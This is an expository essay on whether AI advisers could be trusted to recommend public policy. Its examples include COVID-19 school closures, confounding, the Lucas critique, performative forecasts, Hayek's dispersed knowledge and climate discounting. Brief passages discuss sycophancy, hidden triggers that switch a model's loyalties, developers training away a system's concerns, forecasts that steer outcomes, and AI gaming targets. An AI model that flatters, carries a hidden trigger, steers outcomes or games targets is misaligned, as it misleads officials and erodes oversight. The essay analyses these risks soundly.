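# Whether AI systems that gather all available information could be trusted to recommend policy in humanity's interest

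## What a policy recommendation contains and how an AI system produces one

An AI adviser is an AI system that a government or other public body consults about what to do, whether or not the system is also allowed to act. The most likely candidates at present are large language models, which developers train first to predict text from writing that includes a large share of what people have published, and then to answer questions and follow instructions. Some researchers expect these models, or more capable successors, to advise governments better than human experts do. Sceptics doubt that published writing contains the answers, that developers can give a system the right aims, or that a machine's advice should carry much authority even when it is good.

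An example helps to separate these doubts. In mid-March 2020, as COVID-19 spread through Britain, ministers had to decide whether to close schools. SPI-M-O, the committee of epidemic modellers that served the government, gave advice on the likely effect in its *Consensus view on the impact of school closures on COVID-19* (2020), dated 17 March. The modellers were almost certain that closures would lower the peak of the epidemic. They expected the reproduction number (the average number of people each infected person goes on to infect) to fall by between 10% and 20%. They did not know whether that would take it from above one, where an epidemic grows, to below one, where it shrinks. On 18 March, the government decided to close schools.

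A recommendation to close schools or keep them open rests on four kinds of claims: what the facts are, what each option would cause, how to weigh the results, and who has the right to decide. In March 2020, even the facts were uncertain. The modellers lacked a clear count of current infections and could estimate only that an infected child was perhaps 25% to 75% as likely as an adult to pass on the virus at each contact.

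The causal effect of closing schools is the difference between what happens and what would have happened had they stayed open, which nobody can observe. For SPI-M-O's *Consensus view on the impact of mass school closures* (19 February 2020), modellers assumed that children spread the new virus much as they spread influenza, and warned that the results were very sensitive to this assumption. Their models that simulate individual people suggested that closing schools for 6 to 12 weeks would cut the epidemic's peak by 20–60%, while those that track only the totals in each stage of infection suggested 7.5–30%. Later studies have also disagreed. Fukumoto, McClean and Nakagawa's *No causal effect of school closures in Japan* (2021) matched municipalities with open schools to similar ones with closed schools and found no effect on the spread of the virus. Irons and Raftery's *Optimal pandemic control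 strategies and cost-effectiveness of COVID-19 non-pharmaceutical interventions* (2025) modelled the epidemic in each US state and found that closures reduced transmission.

Irons and Raftery then weighed the options, which meant converting infections, deaths and lost learning into dollars. They estimated that school closures cost the United States $2 trillion in future output because pupils learned less, and that other measures together could have kept deaths as low or lower with schools open. A reader can accept all the estimated effects and still reject the dollar values assigned to them. Some of these disagreements are value conflicts, which would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. The British modellers had considered closures as a way to keep intensive care from overflowing, and their paper of 17 March does not mention lost schooling, so whoever framed the question that way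 had already done part of the weighing.

Legitimacy is the right to make binding decisions for others, which is distinct from being good at making them. With school closures during the Covid-19 pandemic, even the responsibility for planning was unclear. At a hearing of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), counsel read the former prime minister Boris Johnson a statement that nobody in February 2020 had suggested the education department should plan for mass closures, and that the whole of government was waiting for direction from Johnson's office and the Cabinet Office. Johnson disputed that there had been no planning.

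### From the written record to an answer

A large language model learns from the written record by predicting it. Software cuts the training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in the text, the model outputs a probability for every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that the token that actually came next would have received a higher probability. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens. The model stores weights rather than the documents themselves, so it may reproduce a much-quoted claim almost word for word and garble one that appeared only once. Predicting text well requires a great deal of information about the world. But the model is trained to predict what people wrote, including their errors, and how often a claim recurs is a poor guide to whether it is true.

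A model's training data also end at a certain date, called its knowledge cutoff. A model with a cutoff at the end of 2019 would have been trained on a century of writing about influenza but nothing about how COVID-19 spreads among children. Unaided, it would probably have based its answer about schools on influenza, as the human modellers did in February.

Search fills part of the gap. The model generates a query, a search program returns documents, and their text is added to the question. The answer then depends on the wording of the query, how the search program ranks pages, and what people have published. In *Will AI replace policymakers?*, María Pérez-Ortiz mentions The Library of Missing Datasets, an art exhibition about data that nobody collects. In March 2020, for example, a search could not have found the rate at which children transmitted a months-old virus, because nobody had yet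 collected the data.

A model trained only to predict text continues documents and does not reliably answer questions. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers and on ratings of its own attempts, which makes the kinds of answer that score well more probable. Some of the standards for a good answer are written rules. In a 2024 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, the researcher Carl Shulman described the AI company Anthropic's method, in which a model instead of human raters compares two responses using a rule that might favour the less offensive or less power-seeking one.

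Much of what a minister would see comes from this later training, including how firmly the answer is worded and whether it names one option or several. If raters reward agreeable answers, the training produces sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. The essay *Reasons not to trust AI* adds that developers have their own interests, and that people should expect these to drive how an AI system behaves. No step in the process adds up all human knowledge and reports the total, so two companies could train on the same texts and produce advisers that disagree about schools.

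### Grounds for trust

For policy purposes, trusting an adviser means relying on it with good reason. Philosophers often require more. *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) explains that, on the usual distinction, people rely on a thing when they predict its behaviour from past performance, and trust a person when they also believe something about that person's motives or commitments. On this view, talk of trusting machines can seem mistaken. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who sat on the European Commission's expert group on AI ethics, called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" (quoted in *Keep Trusting*). This objection is more about the word than the risk. A minister who acts on a model's advice may be harmed because the advice is bad or serves somebody else, whatever one calls the relationship.

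Three things can justify relying on an AI adviser: competence, the right aims and accountability. A competent adviser gets the facts and the effects of policies right often enough. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues the aims it is meant to pursue, and Manzini and colleagues extend the idea to the developers, whose incentives may differ from those of the people who use the system. Shulman gives the example of a regulator who asks ChatGPT how to regulate OpenAI, the company that makes it, and receives a proposal very favourable to OpenAI. Accountability means that outsiders can check the advice and somebody answers for it when it goes wrong. Hospital patients know little about the staff's motives, but they can still rely on professional certification and the law. Manzini and colleagues want users of AI to rely similarly on evidence about the system's design, the practices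 of the organisation behind it and oversight by third parties.

An AI system's competence mainly affects how well it establishes the facts and predicts what each option would cause. Its aims matter most when it weighs the options, because a slanted adviser can do damage there without stating anything false. A system could deserve trust on all three counts and still have no more authority to close a school than the modellers had in 2020, when they advised ministers, who made the decisions. A government that asks an AI system the same question can keep that division, though requiring a person to approve the system's recommendations does not guarantee that the person will really judge them.

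### The case for AI advisers

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman argues that cheap and demonstrably reliable AI advice would have changed the course of COVID-19 at almost every stage, starting before the outbreak. The pandemic did more than $10 trillion of damage, and people who studied pandemics already knew that something on that scale could come. Shulman reckons it would be worth spending $100 billion in one year to block a pandemic in the next. That calculation would have been hard to ignore coming from an adviser that everyone knew to be accurate, and some of the money would have gone to surveillance able to identify a new pathogen when the first patients reached hospitals in Wuhan.

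Local officials there may have had reasons to play the outbreak down, since a panic could end their careers. Shulman supposes that each official has an adviser that recommends what serves the country as a whole. Escalating the alarm would then be the safe choice for the officials too, because they could point to the advice if anyone complained. National leaders would have forecasts of what an uncontrolled epidemic would do to the economy and to their own standing. While containment was still possible, advisers would judge whether a given contact tracing system was good enough and, if not, what to change.

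In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention botched its own test for the virus while preventing others from testing. An adviser that the president trusted would have identified this obstacle and forecast how much it would hurt the president at the next election. Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that paid in advance to mass-produce vaccines, deserved at least ten times the money in Shulman's view, and European governments that haggled over vaccine prices lost $10 or $100 for every dollar they saved. Challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers, could have brought vaccines forward by months. The adviser's work in such cases is routine, such as finding that a committee went home for the weekend when it could have decided three days earlier.

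Most of these steps happen because officials want to avoid blame. Officials often choose what they can defend over what is best, and a public, credible recommendation changes what they can defend. They can cite it if they follow it, but they look much worse if they ignore it and fail, because everyone could see the best estimate beforehand.

The argument assumes a good deal, and Shulman is open about most of it:

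- The advisers have a record of accuracy on questions with known answers (whether current systems are building one is a matter for forecasting tests).
- Rival parties can verify that the advice is honest, either themselves or through people they trust.
- The advice is visible to the public, at least where it is meant to move voters and officials.
- Developers have solved alignment, so that a capable system does not pursue some aim of its own.

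To verify what AI systems report, Shulman proposes that computer scientists on the left and the right each train models to predict accurately, and use interpretability techniques, which examine a network's internal workings, to find what the models represent as true. If groups with opposed interests keep getting the same answers, a bystander has a reason to believe them. Researchers could also reward a model for deceiving them while it follows a set of rules for sound reasoning, and keep the rules under which deception fails. In 2024 Shulman thought it was very difficult to be sure that a model from another company or country contained no hidden trigger that would switch its loyalties. The hardest period would come early, when one company or state is ahead and the others cannot check its systems themselves.

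Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, objected that some social questions may be unanswerable without experiments, however intelligent the adviser. Shulman replied that some people already forecast such things better than others, so there is skill to improve on. That is a fair reply, but it applies better to some steps than to others. Good advice could have told a person with power about the failed test and the committee's weekend, because somebody already knew about them. Advice on school closures, which Shulman mentions only in passing, depended partly on how readily children spread the virus, and nobody knew that.

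Wiblin also pointed out that politics is a contest, so the opposition could have asked its own advisers how to delay the vaccine until after the election. Shulman's answer is that sabotage works only when voters blame the wrong people, and that even if just 5% of voters took honest advice about whom to blame, they could swing elections. But the advisers' aim changes during the story, from the good of the country in Wuhan to a president's re-election in Washington. The president's adviser helps the public because a fast vaccine happened to suit both the president and the public. Relying on blame also creates a problem, because the more an official stands to lose by departing from the advice, the closer the advisers come to making the decision themselves.

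In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Ben Goldhaber applies similar reasoning to a possible danger from AI itself, an intelligence explosion, which is a runaway process in which AI systems design ever more capable successors. He assumes that people turn to AI advisers they trust, that the advisers deserve this trust because they use reliable methods for finding out what is true, and that different advisers and their users share enough of those methods to find one another's reasoning credible. Goldhaber argues that the advisers would then warn against an intelligence explosion if and only if it was dangerous, and that humanity could coordinate in response.

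Goldhaber sketches two ways this might happen. In the first, nearly everyone has such an adviser. People learn that uncontrolled development threatens them and that most others have reached the same conclusion, and a supermajority then turns against it. In the second, governments that might sabotage each other's AI projects receive good strategic advice, know that their rivals have it too, and settle on verifiable restraint. Goldhaber insists that nobody should build advisers to promote a particular policy, because people would no longer trust advisers whose answers were chosen in advance.

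This proposal adds shared methods to Shulman's, since accurate advice does little for coordination if each side believes only its own AI system. Goldhaber assumes that the advisers will produce good answers, but worries that people may be unable to confirm that the answers are good, that groups will falsely advertise their systems as truthful, and that human decision-makers will gradually lose their role. Goldhaber's follow-up, *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion*, adds that developers have an incentive to train away any concerns their systems express about AI development. A comment on that essay challenges the assumption of good answers, arguing that AI systems do best where data and feedback are plentiful, as in games, mathematics and programming, and lag behind in philosophy and long-range strategy, the subjects on which Goldhaber most wants advice.

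### Human advisers as the comparison

Governments already take advice from people, so an AI adviser is worth having only if it is better than those people or makes them better. Judging by the advice given in 2020, that standard is not very high. Patrick Vallance, then the British government's chief scientific adviser, later said that the scientists had been "wrong" to think they could apply restrictions precisely enough to produce a manageable wave of infections, the BBC reported. Evidence also arrived slowly. Professor Russell Viner told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that he noticed school closures abroad in mid-February and decided to search the literature on schools and coronavirus. A draft of the review reached the chief medical officer between about 15 and 17 March, just before the decision to close schools. A language model with search could now draft such a review in hours, though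 somebody would still have to check it.

Other failures lay with the people who received the advice. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*, the government's scientific advisory group did high-quality work at extreme pace, but ministers had not given it clearly stated objectives. The Inquiry also found that lockdown should have come a week earlier, which modelling suggests would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July 2020. *Children in the Covid-19 Inquiry Module 2 Report*, a briefing from the Children's Rights Alliance for England, relays the finding that ministers made decisions about schools in comparative haste, on limited evidence and with no detailed assessment of the harm to children. An AI adviser could have drafted that assessment overnight. It could also have pointed out that nobody had said how much lost schooling a given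 reduction in infections was worth, but ministers would still have had to decide that themselves.

Human advisers and AI systems each have some advantages in accountability. Vallance and Viner could explain their advice to a public inquiry years later, from memory and notes. If a developer has kept the model, investigators can ask it the original question again, changing one assumption at a time to see whether the advice changes, which nobody can do with a chief scientist. But a model has no career to lose, so the penalty for bad advice has to fall on the developer, or on the officials who chose the system and acted on its advice.

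## What records of the past can and cannot show about a new policy

The written record describes policies that were adopted and people whose behavior depended partly on the rules they lived under. A minister who asks for advice wants to know what would happen in their country next year, under a rule that may be new. Any adviser therefore has to extrapolate, or draw conclusions about cases outside the range of the data. Extrapolation can fail for several unrelated reasons, and more data help with only some of them.

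### The problem of induction

In 1739 the Scottish philosopher David Hume asked what reason anyone has to expect the next case to be like earlier ones, such as expecting bread to nourish people tomorrow because it always has. Henderson sets out Hume's argument as a dilemma in *The Problem of Induction*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Inferring the future from the past requires the premise that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Logic alone cannot establish this premise, because there is no contradiction in supposing that the course of nature changes. Experience cannot establish it either, because arguing that nature will stay uniform since it has been uniform so far already assumes the premise. Hume concluded that people make such inferences out of habit.

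Kant replied that people can know some truths about cause and effect without learning them from experience, because experience would be impossible without them. David Armstrong and others hold that inferring the best explanation of the evidence is part of being rational. Some philosophers accept Hume's conclusion and defend induction only as a sensible method for anyone who wants to make predictions.

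No answer to Hume's argument is generally accepted, but this matters little in choosing an adviser. The argument applies to every inference from experience, so it counts against an epidemiologist who has studied forty outbreaks as much as against a language model trained on reports of all of them. A minister who rejected AI advice on these grounds would have to reject human advice too.

In practice, an adviser has to judge which past patterns will continue, because nobody expects the future to resemble the past in every respect. Suppose that pupils who get one hour of tutoring a week gain 5 points on a test, and those who get two hours gain 8. Each extra hour might add 60% as much as the hour before, or it might add two points less. Both rules fit the results exactly, but for six hours a week the first predicts a gain of about 12 points and the second predicts no gain. Results from a million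 more pupils with two hours or less would not help us choose between the rules. Knowing how quickly children tire might help, and either a teacher or an AI system could provide that information.

### Why a larger sample does not cure confounding

To estimate a causal effect, researchers usually compare people who had a policy with people who did not. The comparison misleads if the two groups differed to begin with. Suppose that 90% of the districts with a tutoring programme are poor, against 30% of the districts without one, and that pupils pass their exams at these rates:

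| | Poor districts | Rich districts | All districts |
|---|---|---|---|
| With tutoring | 55% | 85% | 58% |
| Without tutoring | 45% | 75% | 66% |

Pass rates are 10 points higher with tutoring in both poor and rich districts. Overall, though, they are 8 points lower, because the 58% rate with tutoring comes mostly from poor districts (0.9 × 55 + 0.1 × 85) and the 66% rate without it comes mostly from rich ones (0.3 × 45 + 0.7 × 75). Poverty is a confounder here, meaning that it affects both who gets the policy and how they fare. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox, though Dong, Cai and Zhao argue in *Simpson’s Paradox Beyond Confounding* that confounding does not explain every case.

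A larger sample makes the wrong estimate more precise. With 1,000 pupils in each group, the harm from tutoring is estimated at 4 to 12 points, using a 95% margin of error. With 100,000 in each group, the range narrows to 7.6 to 8.4 points. If poverty is the only other relevant difference between the districts, tutoring actually adds 10 points, which is far outside both ranges.

Another kind of data does help. An adviser that also had each district's poverty rate could compare equally poor districts and recover the 10 points. This is a good argument for giving an adviser everything on record, since more measured variables let an analyst adjust for more confounders. But the analyst has to know which variables to adjust for. Suppose the records include attendance. If tutoring improves attendance and attendance improves results, then comparing only pupils with equal attendance hides part of the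 benefit. If attendance was already poor in the districts that chose tutoring, ignoring it makes tutoring look worse than it is. The same figures could fit either explanation. *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) states the general rule that causal analysis relies on assumptions that nobody can deduce from non-experimental data.

Judea Pearl's notation makes the distinction exact. P(pass | tutoring) is the pass rate among pupils who happen to have tutoring, which is 58%. P(pass | do(tutoring)) is what the pass rate would be if the government gave tutoring to everyone. If the two groups of districts are equally large, then 60% of all districts are poor, and P(pass | do(tutoring)) is 67%, compared with 57% if nobody had tutoring. Pearl's do-calculus consists of three rules for converting "do" expressions into ordinary ones, given a diagram of what causes what. Other researchers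 have proved the rules complete, meaning that if the rules cannot convert an expression, no method can estimate it from observation alone without further assumptions, however large the sample.

Large language models have an advantage over a program that sees only tables of outcomes, because their training texts include reports of experiments and a great deal about how schools work. They can learn causal knowledge that other people established, but they can also pick up the misleading 8-point gap if enough newspapers printed it.

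### Experiments, and carrying their results elsewhere

The most reliable way to avoid confounding is a randomised experiment. If officials toss a coin to decide whether each district gets tutoring, its chance of getting it doesn't depend on whether it is rich or poor, or on differences that nobody has thought to measure. An AI adviser can propose and design the trial, but somebody still has to run it.

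The trial then gives an answer for the place that held it. Pearl and Bareinboim studied when researchers can transport such a result, meaning apply it to a population where they can only observe. In their example, a trial in Los Angeles measures a treatment's effect for each age group, and the question is what the treatment would do in New York, where people are older. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, the answer is the Los Angeles effects, reweighted by New York's ages:

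P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z)

Here x is the treatment, y is the outcome and z is the age group. The asterisk marks New York, and the sum runs over the age groups. Suppose tutoring adds 12 points for younger pupils and 4 for older ones. A trial in a city with equal numbers of each would show an average gain of 8 points, but the expected gain in a city where three-quarters of the pupils are older is 6.

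The condition about equal effects is easy to break. Pearl and Bareinboim replace age with language proficiency, which is correlated with age but affects neither the treatment nor the outcome. The Los Angeles average applies unchanged if the cities' ages are the same and New Yorkers learn the language younger, but it may not apply if New Yorkers are older. Data on proficiency alone cannot distinguish these cases, so the analyst needs to know why proficiency differs between the cities. Pearl and Bareinboim mark on a causal diagram each process that might work differently in the new place, then calculate whether the result still carries over, which it cannot if every process might differ.

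They also complain that researchers would rather list threats to a generalisation than state the assumptions that would justify it, because a list of threats looks prudent and a stated assumption invites attack. The complaint applies to much scepticism about AI advice. If an adviser states the assumptions behind its extrapolation, people can check them. A language model can state them as readily as a statistician can, though its measured accuracy in predicting treatment effects is a separate matter.

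Expanding a policy can cause problems even within the same country. A trial in 50 districts can hire the best tutors available, but a national programme also has to hire less able ones.

### When people respond to the rule

In the tutoring example, the effect stays the same while researchers look for it. But many policies work partly through what people expect, and changing such a policy can change the effect itself. The classic example is the Phillips curve, a pattern in which unemployment tends to be low when inflation is high. By the 1960s, some economists took it to mean that a government could increase employment by accepting a little more inflation. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas explained in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* why that would not work.

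In Lucas's model, producers see the price of their own goods rise but cannot tell at once whether demand for those goods has grown or all prices are going up. They assume a bit of both and produce more. Output therefore exceeds its normal level only when prices rise faster than people expected. Suppose inflation averages 2% and everyone expects that. In years when it happens to reach 4%, output is high, so an economist who plots the data finds that higher inflation reliably accompanies higher output. Then the government makes 4% the norm. Once people expect 4%, producers no longer mistake it for growing demand for their own goods, and output returns to normal while inflation stays at 4%.

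The slope also changes, because it depends on the share of an unexpected price rise that producers attribute to their own market. That share is τ²/(σ² + τ²), where τ² is the variance of prices between markets and σ² is the variance of the general price level around what people expected. If the two variances are equal, the share is a half. If an erratic policy then triples σ², the share falls to a quarter and producers respond half as much. A government that keeps using surprises to raise output therefore makes each surprise less effective.

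The historical record partly supports Lucas. The economist Peter Ireland, quoted in an article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, judged that the Federal Reserve's attempts to exploit the Phillips curve in the 1970s raised both unemployment and inflation, though many Keynesian economists blame other causes. *The Phillips Curve and the Lucas Critique*, by Alogoskoufis and Smith, used more than a century of British data and nearly a century of American data, and found that the wage equations shifted substantially when the monetary system changed, in 1914 and again in the late 1960s. *The Lucas Critique and the Volcker Deflation*, by Blanchard, found that the Federal Reserve's change of policy in October 1979 had little direct effect on the Phillips curve until at least 1982, although the relation between short-term and long-term interest rates did shift. So an old pattern may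 survive a new policy for a few years, but it is hard to know beforehand which patterns will.

Lucas also concluded that success in short-term forecasting does not show that a model can evaluate policies. Forecasters of the time kept correcting their equations for recent errors. This kept the forecasts accurate while policy stayed much the same, but it did not show what a different policy would do. An AI system could likewise have an excellent record of forecasting next quarter's inflation and still be poor at predicting the effects of a new monetary rule.

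The best reply to the critique is Lucas's own: model why people behave as they do. Earlier economists had estimated the effect of an investment tax credit as if firms believed it was permanent. But a firm that expects the credit to vanish next year has good reason to buy machines now. Lucas considered a credit that is typically off for five years and on for one. He calculated that when it came on, it would raise the capital firms want by about 4.5 times as much as the standard method implied, or somewhat less with realistic delays. Such a calculation works only if firms know how the credit tends to come and go, and the forecaster knows what firms believe. Lucas wrote that policy makers who want to predict how citizens will respond "must take the latter into their confidence". He thought that no conceivable model could forecast the effects of arbitrary, unannounced decisions.

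Researchers have begun to simulate people's responses instead. In *LLM Economist* (2025), language models play citizens with incomes and backgrounds drawn from census statistics, who react to taxes and vote periodically on who should set them. The paper presents this voting as a way to mitigate the Lucas critique, because the rules change along with the economy. But the simulated reactions draw on the same written record as the policy advice. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) cites findings that groups of simulated agents move towards consensus where real people would keep disagreeing, and that chat models have consistent political leanings.

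*Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting* (Dubey, Gupta and Agarwal, 2026) places a language model inside six standard macroeconomic simulators. The model chooses a policy each turn and receives a score based on the simulated results. This can catch plausible advice that conflicts with the economics in the simulator, but it cannot show that the economics describes people's behavior correctly.

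### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Publishing a forecast can change behaviour even if no rule changes. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank charges a high interest rate to a customer it thinks is likely to default, and the high rate makes default more likely.

Other forecasts can become wrong because they are published. Suppose a health ministry forecasts next month's infections, and people take more care the higher the number, so that cases equal 1,000 minus 0.6 times the published forecast. Publishing a forecast of 1,000 results in 400 cases, while publishing 400 results in 760. The only forecast that comes true is the number f that satisfies f = 1,000 − 0.6f, which is 1,000 divided by 1.6, or 625.

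In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded from this kind of feedback that economic theory and statistics could never produce valid economic forecasts, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in *Performative Prediction*. In 1954 Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed that at least one forecast will still come true if a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. On a square graph of outcomes against forecasts, an unbroken line from the left side to the right must touch the diagonal, where the forecast equals the outcome.

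The ministry still has to find that forecast without knowing the 0.6. It could publish a number, see what happens, and publish the result as the next forecast. Starting from 1,000, this gives 400, 760, 544, 674 and 596, and closes in on 625. If people reacted twice as strongly, with a factor of 1.2, the forecasts would swing further from the correct value, about 455, with each round. Perdomo and colleagues proved more generally that retraining a model on data its own predictions influenced leads to a stable result if people's responses are weak enough and the measure of error is suitably well behaved, and that otherwise it may not.

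Later proofs relaxed these conditions. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that forecasters who may randomise can always find valid predictions efficiently, however abruptly people respond. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of continually updated methods stabilises however people respond. These methods learn from repetition, so they suit monthly case counts but not a first national school closure.

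A ministry could try to estimate the 0.6 from past forecasts, but the estimate would be confounded, because the ministry will have published high forecasts when outbreaks were bad. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) points out that releasing a prediction is an intervention, so estimating its effect is a causal problem like any other.

The ministry also probably should not aim for the forecast that comes true, because the accurate forecast is followed by 625 infections and the wildly wrong forecast of 1,000 is followed by only 400. Perdomo shows that predictions can match outcomes perfectly on average and still explain none of the variation between people. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, where a forecaster predicts the world as it is, from steering, where the forecaster moves the world towards outcomes that suit the forecast. A developer who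 trained an adviser purely for accuracy would reward both. The ministry could not publish a forecast of 1,000 every month, though, because people would notice the exaggeration and stop reacting, much as producers in Lucas's model stop reacting to expected inflation. It would do better to publish a conditional forecast of 1,000 cases if people carry on as they are and fewer if they take stated precautions.

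Targets create a similar problem. According to Goodhart's law, a measure tends to become unreliable once people use it to control behaviour. Suppose that 60 out of 100 pupils pass an exam and the government starts to pay schools by their pass rate. A head teacher who persuades 20 pupils who would have failed not to sit the exam raises the rate from 60% to 75% without improving anyone's education. Pearl and Bareinboim describe a related problem in medicine. Once a long trial finds that cholesterol predicts heart disease, manufacturers rush to sell substances that lower cholesterol. Cholesterol levels in the population then change, and researchers have to reassess how well the drug they first tested prevents heart disease.

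Past data are of limited use in predicting how people will game a new target, because nobody had a reason to game it before. An AI adviser told to raise the exam pass rate could search through far more ways of doing so than a civil servant could, including bad ones. Governments can protect themselves by keeping a second measure that nobody is rewarded for improving, such as a test given to a random sample of all pupils.

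### What "all available information" leaves out

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that no single mind ever has all the facts an economy runs on. People use scientific knowledge, but also what he called knowledge of the circumstances of time and place, such as which machine stands idle, who has surplus stock, or which ship is about to sail half empty. Statistics lose much of this because compilers lump together items that differ in location or quality, and those differences may be crucial to a decision. Hayek concluded that the "man on the spot" has to make many of the decisions, using prices to learn what he needs to know about the rest of the world. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and users economise, and hardly any of them need to know whether a mine closed or somebody found a new use for the metal.

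In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) reply that AI is removing the obstacle. They model a firm with a headquarters and two local managers. When only the managers can hold the local knowledge, the firm produces more if they also control the assets it concerns. If AI can record and share that knowledge, central control can work better, especially where local decisions depend on one another. They cite Walmart, where software centrally analyses detailed sales data from the shops. AI may even reach tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot explain. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) describes a method in which language models learn from experts' decisions and put the underlying knowledge into words for novices.

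Goldfarb answers in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* that AI can give local decision-makers the knowledge held at the centre. A restaurant owner with a capable AI system could forecast demand and manage stock as well as a franchise's head office does, and would then need the head office less. The economist Daron Acemoglu goes further in a 2023 Khaleej Times column, reading Hayek as implying that even an all-powerful language model could not deal with dispersed information.

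Acemoglu's reading seems too strong for knowledge that leaves a trace in sales, deliveries or decisions, much of which AI systems can now gather. Other knowledge is harder to collect. A head teacher who expects cuts if pupil numbers fall may not report the fall, and people often find out what they would give up for something only when they have to pay for it. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) credits Hayek with shifting the debate from how to solve a known problem to how to discover scattered knowledge. An adviser could still recommend policies that use knowledge it has not collected. For example, the government could fund tutoring and let each school choose the pupils, drawing on what its teachers know.

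Officials make some decisions in conversations that nobody records. Agencies also announce successful pilots more readily than failed ones, so a model trained on public documents may overestimate how often pilots succeed. An untried policy has no recorded outcomes, but an adviser can still reason from its parts. For example, in a country without a carbon tax, an adviser can use data on how drivers respond to higher petrol prices. This works best if the parts do not affect one another and the new policy is not much larger than anything in the data.

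Unprecedented events are even harder to predict, so people modelling COVID-19 in February 2020 fell back on data about influenza. Researchers can test how well AI models handle later events by training them only on older texts. Human experts also lack knowledge of unprecedented events, and both they and AI systems can learn more by asking for new observations. In a new epidemic, a week of testing in a few hundred households may be more informative than all existing records.

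### Choosing without a reliable forecast

A government can sometimes choose a policy that it can correct later. In the 1930s the economist Oskar Lange proposed that the board running a planned economy set prices, watch for shortages and surpluses, and adjust the prices in response. Similarly, a ministry could introduce tutoring in a randomly chosen tenth of its districts and expand the programme only if results improve. An AI adviser that monitored the results could speed up each correction.

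Reversible trials have two weaknesses. First, ending a trial may not undo its harm, since students cannot easily regain the months of learning they lose while a school is closed. Second, people who know that a measure is temporary may respond differently, as firms do to Lucas's tax credit, so a successful trial can be misleading about how the permanent policy would work.

Where a trial would take too long, a government can look for an option that does tolerably across many possible futures. Suppose that ministers can keep schools open, close them, or have half the pupils attend each week, and that nobody knows how readily children spread a new virus. The total harm, in invented units, might be:

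| | Children spread it little | Children spread it readily |
|---|---|---|
| Keep schools open | 0 | 100 |
| Half attend each week | 25 | 70 |
| Close schools | 60 | 60 |

Whether or not children spread the virus readily, another option would do less harm than half attendance. But half attendance does at most 25 units more harm than the best option, compared with up to 40 for keeping schools open and up to 60 for closing them. It also has the lowest expected harm if the probability that children spread the virus readily is between about 45% and 78%, so an adviser that could not tell whether the probability was 50% or 75% could still usefully recommend it.

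An AI system can compare thousands of options across thousands of simulated futures, while a committee might discuss five options. This comparison protects only against futures that a person or program has included. It also requires a figure for the harm each option would cause in each future, so somebody has to decide, for example, how much illness is as bad as a month of lost schooling.

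## Why facts alone do not settle what is in humanity's interest

An AI adviser could know exactly how many infections a month of school closures would prevent, and how far pupils would fall behind, and still have no basis for a recommendation. It would also need to know how bad an infection is compared with a lost lesson. In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume observed that moral writers move without remark from statements joined by "is" to statements joined by "ought". He found it "altogether inconceivable" that the second kind could be deduced from the first.

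Interpreters disagree about what Hume meant about moving from "is" to "ought", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* explains. On the dominant twentieth-century reading, no conclusion about what ought to be follows from purely factual premises. "Closing schools would prevent 10,000 infections" does not imply that the government ought to close them without a further premise such as "preventing 10,000 infections matters more than the lessons". Others think Hume meant only that people need feelings as well as reasoning to discover right and wrong, and can then reason from facts to new moral conclusions. On either reading, an AI adviser needs a source of values in addition to facts.

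Hume thought reason could change desires that rest on mistakes, either about what exists or about how to get what we want, because these desires give way once someone corrects the mistake. A parent who wants schools closed because they believe the virus kills one infected child in fifty will probably reconsider on learning the true figure. A good deal of political disagreement may be of this kind, and a well-informed adviser could reduce it, but conflicts between values would remain.

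A language model's training data include millions of sentences containing "ought", but these contradict one another. The number of people who have written down a moral opinion is a fact about those people, so a reader can accept that fact and still reject the opinion.

### A trillion dollars in a hundred years

Climate policy offers a well-documented example of values inside a calculation. Suppose that emissions today will cause $1 trillion of damage in 100 years. To decide how much to spend on preventing it, economists convert the future sum into a present one with a discount rate, which they often build from the Ramsey formula:

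r = δ + ηg

Here δ is pure time preference, the rate at which well-being counts for less merely because it comes later, and g is the growth rate of consumption per person. The elasticity η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses importance as people get richer. If people a century from now are richer than people today, an extra dollar will matter less to them.

The economist Nicholas Stern led a review for the British government in 2006 that called for rapid and deep cuts in emissions. The American economist William Nordhaus favoured a more gradual approach. Their inputs give very different answers:

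| | Stern | Nordhaus |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference (δ) | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| Elasticity (η) | 1 | 2 |
| Growth (g) | 1.3% | 2% |
| Discount rate (r) | 1.4% | 5.5% |
| Present value of the damage | $249 billion | $4.7 billion |

Nordhaus has also used other figures. In *Discounting for climate change*, Greaves lists a δ of 1% and a total discount rate of 5% for Nordhaus's 2008 book.

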